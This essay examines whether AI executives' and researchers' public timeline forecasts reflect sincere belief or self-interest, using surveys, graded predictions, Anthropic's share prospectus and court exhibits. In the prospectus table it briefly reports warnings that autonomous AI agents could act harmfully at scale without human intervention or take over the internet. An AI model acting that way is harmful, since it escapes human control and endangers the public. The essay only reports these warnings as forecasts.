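Survey organisers also have incentives. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders interested in the dangers of AI, paid for ESPAI. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It also says that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias. Grace and colleagues published the questions and the anonymised answers, so critics can check for bias themselves.

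### Twenty-three percent of what?

LEAP's best-known comparison with company leaders used a misreported number. In the first wave, the institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

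Panelists hadn't given that probability. The institute had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. Two experts can both answer 23 percent and expect very different things:

- One is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, so she sees no chance that most of them will.
- The other thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will.

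The forum post that criticised the survey raised this problem in November 2025. One of the LEAP report's authors defended the question because a panel vote in 2030 will give the institute a result it can use to reward accurate answers. Without that vote, it would be hard to settle whether the world had matched a page-long description. But in December the institute revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Wladawsky-Berger, writing that month, gave the original version.

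The post also objected to the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher. Panelists couldn't choose a scenario in which progress stalled, and a critic might suspect that the choices nudged them toward expecting more progress. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute could test this by showing half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress.

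After the correction, readers can no longer say that experts gave company leaders' claims a 23 percent chance, but LEAP's separate forecasts about jobs still fell well short of those claims.

### Closer comparisons

A better test would compare public and private answers from similar people. AI Impacts tried this some years ago with the predictions Armstrong and Sotala had studied. It found that survey respondents expected human-level AI roughly a decade later than people who volunteered public predictions did. The comparison was rough and didn't control for most differences between the groups. Publication bias toward early dates could also explain the result, since surveys reach people who would never have raised the subject.

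Anonymous answers about AI risk may be bleaker than public ones, but the evidence is weak. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey of 44 people who work on AI safety. One commenter had expected the results to fall near the middle of about 15 earlier estimates, many from single individuals. They were about the fourth highest, and well above the commenter's prediction. Safety researchers may have been softening their public estimates to seem reasonable. But the 44 respondents weren't the same people as the earlier forecasters, and a single survey could easily land above the middle by chance.

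Interviews also let researchers speak away from an audience. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, so the public split between companies and universities also appeared in these interviews.

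Surveys of company staff are the most direct evidence of whether executives say things their own colleagues don't believe. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results.

| Belief | Anthropic staff | American public |
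|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91 percent | 39 percent of adults |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5 percent of workers |
| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59 percent | 26 percent of adults who use AI at work |

In an anonymous survey, nine in ten of Amodei's employees expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If he were inventing early dates for investors, one might expect them to be much more doubtful. But a single discovery is a lower bar than his "powerful AI", so many of them could expect one by 2030 and still think his dates are too early.

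The survey is a better test for lies than for sincere bias. Anthropic's staff chose to work there, many have shares in the company, and their employer asked the questions. Staff may also have learned something the public hasn't, since they report much larger time savings from AI in their own work. Anthropic published the results five weeks before it sold shares to the public, and staff confidence could have helped the sale.

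Employees of AI companies have also made strong claims under their own names. The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,171 of them as signatories at one count, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the leading laboratories have nearly built AI that surpasses the most capable humans by almost any measure of intelligence. But the letter gives no probabilities or dates, so nobody can check whether the signatories would give different numbers in private.

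### The same question, with and without a name

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would properly test whether anonymity changes what AI researchers predict. A researcher would recruit, say, 800 AI scientists who agree in advance to answer either publicly or anonymously, and randomly assign half to each condition. The scientists in the public group would know that their names would appear beside their answers on a website, while those in the anonymous group would know that nobody could trace their answers. Both groups would answer the same questions about AGI and extinction on the same day.

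Random assignment would make the two groups differ only in publicity and by chance. If 50 percent of the anonymous group put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more, and only 40 percent of the named group did, then publicity would be making people state lower risks. With about 385 people in each group, a researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. ESPAI had more than three times the total of about 770 respondents this would require, and AI Impacts already assigns different question wordings at random.

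The researcher could also survey everyone twice, a few months apart, once by name and once anonymously, to see which individuals changed their answers. But people may remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent, so half should take the anonymous version first.

Some employees won't trust a promise of anonymity, especially if they once signed an agreement not to criticise their company. A survey can protect them by having each person flip a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from the person's opinion. If 65 percent of the group answers "yes" when asked whether their employer is moving too fast, about 50 points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who told the truth, so about 30 percent of the group thinks so.

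People who agree to have their names published may be unusually bold, and those who refuse may have the most to hide. The researcher should therefore report how many refused and where they work. There are too few heads of leading AI companies to divide into two groups, so the experiment could measure how publicity affects engineers and academics but not how it affects Altman or Amodei.

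## How accurate have the public predictions been?

Enough deadlines have passed since 2015 to compare some public predictions about AI with what happened, regardless of what the speakers privately believed. Few of the predictions came with a clear test, so anyone grading them has to choose the date, the scope (one company, an industry or the whole economy) and the measurement that determines whether each one came true.

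The grader also has to decide how much credit to give a prediction that comes true late. Someone who predicts that an event will happen within six months is wrong if it takes a year, but may still have been a better guide than someone who said ten years.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in "three to six months". He was answering a question about jobs, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, and that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

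The deadline was September 2025 at the latest. But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

On the narrowest reading, Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the prediction, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model wrote 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes that the prediction was true within Anthropic. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees and estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that engineers added to the company's shared codebase. The share might have been close to 90 percent with scripts that people run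 once and throw away included, but Redwood doubted that most listeners would count those.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, and at more than 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic considers the later figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand. Its leaders estimate the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), about the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, also gives the 90 percent figure in its headline.

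Amodei may instead have meant the leading AI companies. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code for more than two months, and *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported similar statements from OpenAI. These statements from individual engineers don't establish a company average, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole software industry.

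The available industry figures are rough. When the chief executive's prediction fell due, The Information asked Claude, the company's own chatbot, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and, citing surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into production. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that, a year later, agents started more than 40 percent of the pull requests, or proposed changes, on the code-hosting platform GitHub, up from 17 percent in March 2026. A pull request may contain one line or thousands, and people also use AI to write the ones they open themselves, so the GitHub percentages can't be converted into a share of code.

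| Whose code | Around the deadline | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50 percent | Over 80 percent (May 2026) | Missed, but close eight months late |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Perhaps near 90 percent | 90 percent or more | Possibly right on time |
| Google, new code | 50 percent | 75 percent (April 2026) | Missed |
| All software | Roughly 20 to 40 percent | No direct measure | Missed |

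Redwood Research also tried to work out how wrong Amodei was. It interpreted his words as giving the prediction a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months, and so a 35 percent chance of failing, as it did. A doubter who had put the chance of failure at 70 percent would have given the actual outcome twice as much probability. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true after 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026, and Anthropic's figure for May 2026 suggests that this estimate was about right or slightly early. An error of that size matters a lot to a company that has fired its programmers, but hardly at all to a student deciding whether to become one.

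A correct prediction about AI-written code would also have meant less than it seemed to. In a note on Anthropic researchers' productivity, METR (2026) suggested that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, and that people now produce a lot of code that was not worth writing before. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in a report on its Mythos model, which METR cites, Anthropic said that its research and development as a whole had sped up by "well short of" a factor of two.

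### Executives, researchers and sceptics

The table lists some of the best-known predictions whose deadlines have passed or soon will. The verdicts come mainly from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and from *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review posted on a forum.

| Speaker | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed, judged by the number of radiologists |
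| Elon Musk | AI is "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, though coding agents were spreading |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Correct |
| Gary Marcus | No AI system solves more than four of a set of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| OpenAI | An AI "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
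| Elon Musk | Superintelligence | End of 2026 | Open until 31 December |

Musk first predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably" surpass any single human the next year. In 2025 he gave a later date but sounded more certain, saying that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as AI smarter than any human at anything, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

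Whether Altman was right about agents depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that agents sold as personal assistants struggled to attract users in 2025. Coding agents did much better. By that September, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million. Going by GitHub's figures, agents had clearly joined at least one profession by the autumn of 2026, so Altman's prediction came true a year or less late for software and hasn't yet come true for most other jobs.

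OpenAI's prediction of an automated research intern is the clearest success by an executive, but the prediction was hedged and OpenAI judged the result itself. In October 2025 Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He could have said the same if he thought the chance was 30 percent. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published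 the assessment.

Fortune (2026) reported that one of those measurements was 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This ratio shows that the organisation used agents heavily, but not that their work was good. The achievement is still believable, because Anthropic had already found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. An outside test with a definition fixed in 2025 would have been more convincing.

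Amodei has also assessed his own predictions. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there", though he hadn't foreseen how far ahead coding would get. A two-year error is small for a forecast made in 2015 about 2026, but it is at least as long as the whole period covered by a forecast that AI is one or two years away. In 2025, Anthropic officially expected AI with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, so its next important prediction can soon be checked.

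Hinton made the most famous error by a researcher. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage, so AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton wrong. His advice was certainly bad, but a count of radiologists doesn't test whether deep learning does better than them. Hospitals might employ more radiologists even if software read scans better, for instance because patients have more scans or the law requires a doctor's signature.

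Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bet Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold.

Among the sceptics, Marcus made a precise and correct prediction. He said in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and that he wouldn't be shocked if none were solved. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do one of them, a test of reading comprehension.

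Marcus was less accurate about mathematics. Eric Schmidt said in 2025 that "world-class mathematicians" based on AI would probably emerge within a year. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when Schmidt made a forecast of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If Schmidt's year began in July 2025, his forecast was off by a couple of months. Marcus made a much larger error by dismissing the forecast altogether.

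Marcus's two results are compatible. A sceptic who predicts that AI won't do something by December will usually be right, because most striking advances don't happen in any given few months. Calling an advance a fantasy is a bolder claim, because it has no deadline and can be proved wrong at any later date.

### Experts and superforecasters fell behind

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote a widely read article for 80,000 Hours on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. Eighteen months later, he checked which groups' forecasts had held up. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and when they said "six months", six to eighteen months would have been a better estimate. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' earlier view that company leaders had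 been among the most accurate judges of recent progress.

Todd also found that his own forecasts had been too low. As a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027.

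AI researchers as a group had done no better on mathematics. The fourth ESPAI survey, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, 28 years too late. That median allows for some chance of success by 2026, but most of them evidently thought it unlikely.

Before one of LEAP's surveys had closed, an AI model passed or came close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year. In the survey of April and May 2026 that covered AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's 80 percent time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster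 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The record would have had to double about every seven months, as in the older trend, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, which would give more than six hours by the end of the year, and Todd forecast six. The panel seems to have expected progress to slow to its earlier pace.

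Todd gives the same explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He also misread benchmark scores that were rising exponentially. He treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent more like a rise from 10 to 12, when on an exponential curve it is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

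If one assumption caused most of the misses, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. A superforecaster who expected the old trend to return would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Company leaders expected fast progress and were right, but if progress had slowed in 2025, the ranking might have been reversed even if everyone's judgement had been the same.

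Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 expert survey and judged that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecaster expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs.

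### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains unusually many checkable predictions. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent, which means that a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months in reality.

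The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. It also predicted that AI companies would reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. But OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap was much wider. The scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

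Lifland and Kokotajlo could combine these results in several ways. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They were grading their own predictions, so it is somewhat reassuring that they preferred the lower figures. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace of a central run of their model, but at 66 percent of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

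The pace matters because the scenario's most dramatic events are still to come. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted rate, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario could be right about the pace of revenue and benchmarks and still be wrong about that leap, which the 2025 data doesn't test.

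### How a scorecard can show 20 percent

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026 and found only one correct. The four wrong ones came from Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei. Todd's comparison covers some of the same people and ranks company leaders above the experts. The annual State of AI Report falls in between. It ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later.

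| Scorecard | Who grades | Which claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The site, with checks by two AI models | The "loudest" public predictions | 1 of 5 correct |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | The reviewer, with some self-grading | A convenience sample of specific claims | Mostly too optimistic |
| State of AI Report | Its own authors | Their own predictions, 2018 to 2025 | 33 of 69 correct, 13 partly |
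| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Two of the scenario's authors | Their own numbers for 2025 | About 65 percent of the predicted pace, later 75 |
| Todd | A LEAP panelist | His own forecasts and those of several groups | Most people too slow |

The choice of claims explains part of the disagreement. Predictions get attention for being early or extreme, so a collection of well-known predictions will include many that fail. *2025 in AI predictions* warns of this bias in its own sample, because people who make notable predictions about the next year are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

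Scoring predictions by whether they met their deadlines also favours forecasters who choose later dates, even if those dates are less accurate. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His prediction would have been marked wrong on 1 January 2026. Someone who had predicted a solution by 2054, like the median researcher in the ESPAI survey, would have been marked correct in September 2026. OpenAI published its solution that month, less than nine months after McLau's deadline and 28 years before the researcher's date.

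Measured accuracy also depends on how near misses are scored. The State of AI Report's predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 percent if only full hits count and 45 percent if partial hits earn half a point. The report says its misses have mostly concerned timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022.

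The Ledger's 20 percent is fragile because it comes from such a small sample that one more correct prediction would double it. Its use of AI models as checkers is less of a problem than it sounds, because the site marks Musk wrong even though one of the checkers, Grok, comes from his own company.

Todd's comparison has a different weakness, which is that panelists had to answer fixed questions about benchmarks, while executives chose what to predict and how vaguely to put it. Todd had also argued for short timelines before he did the grading, although he reports his own misses in detail. His finding that panels were too slow on benchmarks is well supported, because the questions and results are public. His rule that "six months" means six to eighteen months is a rougher judgement. It fits Amodei's claim only if one counts Anthropic's code rather than everyone's.

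### Jobs changed less than benchmarks

Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become, but predictions of rapid economic change have been inaccurate so far. One popular account on X said in 2025 that, with six more months of improvement, an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs, but nothing close to that happened. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and he reports that there hasn't been one.

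An older forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus showed a similar pattern. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

Software development shows why a large gain in AI ability can have a modest effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the study could compare firms that had started using them with firms that hadn't yet. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced or the number of people they employed. When firms used AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a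 larger share of changes needed revision.

Suppose writing code takes half the time of a software project, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project then takes 55 percent as long as before, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has run into the same limit and says human code review has become one of its bottlenecks.

Some economic forecasts were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most LEAP panelists expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Customers are buying and using AI faster than forecasters expected, while total employment and output have hardly changed. The executives who predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent by 2030 can't be proven wrong for another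 four years.

### Predictions of catastrophe

Nobody can yet score the estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 percent over the decade to 2036. Extinction would leave nobody to credit him, and survival would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Suppose a listener thinks two people are equally likely to be right, one who puts the risk at 10 percent and one, such as Andrew Ng, who puts it near zero. If humanity survives to 2036, the listener's confidence in the second person should rise only from 50 to about 53 percent, because both people thought survival was more likely than extinction.

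Warnings about smaller and nearer dangers are easier to check. In 2025 Brundage was asked when AI would be capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, and he answered that it seemed to be that year. *2025 in AI predictions* rated this "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had come true. But he predicted what AI could do, not that an incident would happen, so a year without one doesn't show whether he was right.

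## Can self-interest be told apart from honest error?

Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years has several possible explanations. He may be promoting his company, or he may have seen results that outsiders haven't. He may have gone into AI because he already expected it to succeed, or he may just be guessing. Someone who hears only the forecast can't tell which explanation is right, because he would say the same thing in each case.

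The explanations do predict different things elsewhere. The table separates deliberate exaggeration from sincere belief that self-interest has shaped.

| Explanation | What the speaker says in private | What happens when the stake changes | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | Something more cautious | The forecast changes | Errors mostly in the profitable direction |
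| Belief shaped by interest | The same | The forecast may drift slowly | Errors mostly in the profitable direction |
| Private knowledge | The same, with more detail | The forecast stays, and outsiders come round to it | Better than outsiders' |
| Conviction that led to the job | The same | The forecast stays, and it is older than the job | No better than that of outsiders who share the view |
| Chance | The same | No pattern | Errors in both directions |

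A private message that matches a public forecast is evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but it can't tell the other four explanations apart. Checking the accuracy of past forecasts can help do that. By Todd's count, company leaders have been slightly too optimistic, which fits private knowledge mixed with a little bias. Chance is hard to exclude when the record is short. If 64 people toss coins to predict whether each of six milestones will arrive on time, on average one of them will get all six right.

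Dario Amodei's career fits the explanation that his predictions come from conviction. Amodei writes that he trained as a biologist and joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. That gives him a reason to hope for AI to arrive early that is unrelated to Anthropic's share price and would not appear in a financial disclosure.

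### What Anthropic told investors

An executive who exaggerates on podcasts will probably be more careful in a share prospectus, because investors can sue over false statements there. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, six weeks after Amodei called for slower progress.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern. Amodei has publicly put the chance of such a disaster at 10 to 25 percent. The phrase "could pose" is consistent with that estimate, but it would also be consistent with a chance of one in a million.

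*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compared the prospectus with Amodei's September essay. The table adds two points from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who has long worried about AI.

| Subject | Amodei's public statements | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10 to 25 percent | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
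| Autonomous agents | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
| AI that improves itself | A reason to slow down | The core of the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it |
| Slowing down | Companies should do it together | Anthropic won't do it alone, as Mowshowitz reads it |

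Anthropic's prospectus does not deny the danger Amodei warned the public about, but it is vaguer, and readers disagreed about how frank it was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They were probably judging it by different standards, since its warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for an Anthropic essay.

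The length of a company's risk factors is weak evidence of its candour. Anthropic's run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, even though it is not seen as a comparable danger to humanity.

A prospectus is also a biased source, because companies list dangers partly for legal protection and write about losses to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic gave far less space to risks for everyone else. The news site The State of AI had predicted a "translation" of extinction into the language of securities law. Anthropic did this in part, for example by warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, but it also named the existential risk explicitly.

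The warning's timing makes it harder to interpret. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the same phrase in a draft on 28 September, nearly three weeks after Evan Hubinger's public warning. By then, leaving it out would have contradicted one of the company's senior researchers. A draft from August would be better evidence of what Anthropic would have told investors unprompted.

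The passage on self-improving AI is more revealing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Amodei had cited recursive self-improvement in September as a reason for slowing down. Both documents contain the same forecast of where the technology is going, which supports the forecast's sincerity, but they are harder to reconcile on what Anthropic intends to do about it.

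### Blogs, hearings and court exhibits

Sam Altman has discussed extinction with more kinds of audience. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman evidently took the danger seriously in private as well, although he was also proposing a project to Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI.

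Sam Altman was milder in front of the US Senate in May 2023 than he had been on his blog. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line from the blog and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

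An executive who wanted to avoid alarming legislators might behave this way, and so might a witness who followed a senator's lead. Altman also asked the senators to create a licensing agency for powerful AI, which doesn't suggest he was trying to avoid regulation.

Musk's private messages also match his public statements. In February 2023, Altman texted him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", Fortune (2026) reported from the pretrial documents. That same month, he told a conference in Dubai that AI was one of the biggest risks to the future of civilisation. But he was texting the man he had been attacking, so even in private he had a reason to justify the attacks.

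The most damaging exhibit is the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that he wrote about aspiring to $1 billion and called the nonprofit mission "a lie", but the original entry was conditional. He wrote that a commitment to the nonprofit would have been a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit business a few months later. The judge cited the journal when she refused to dismiss the case. The journal is good evidence that Brockman thought about money while helping to run a charity, but it doesn't show when he expected AGI or whether he told anyone a date he didn't believe.

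The main weakness of court documents is that lawyers choose them to win a case. Private messages in which executives repeat their public forecasts would not help either side in a dispute about who betrayed a nonprofit, so few of them would become public. Cross-examination can correct some of this. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that Musk spent three days on the witness stand and that his answers cast some doubt on his version of events. But the questions concerned what happened at OpenAI, and a court is much less able to check what someone expects to happen in 2030.

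### People who left

If self-interest drives a forecast, the forecast should change when the interest disappears. People who leave AI companies are a less useful test of this than they seem, because their views usually either changed before they left or never changed.

- Geoffrey Hinton once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind while he was still at Google and resigned in 2023, aged 75, partly because of that change. He was also ready to retire.
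- Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He held similar views while he owned its shares and after he left. When he refused to sign its exit agreement, he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, though OpenAI later let him keep them.
- Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have begun to vest, and told the public that the danger was urgent.

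Kokotajlo is the best case of the three. He expected fast progress before he had a stake in OpenAI, and still expected it after he became willing to lose that stake, so the shares can't easily explain his view. He could still be wrong, and his own grading of *AI 2027* found that progress has been slower than in the scenario. Someone interested only in alarm would have avoided conceding this.

Yann LeCun provides similar evidence on the sceptical side. His financial interest reversed when he left Meta to start his own company, but his doubts about language models stayed the same.

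People who leave AI companies also acquire new stakes. Kokotajlo runs a forecasting nonprofit that depends on people taking forecasts of rapid progress seriously. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention to AI risk that Coxon's resignation set off, and a large share of that attention went to him.

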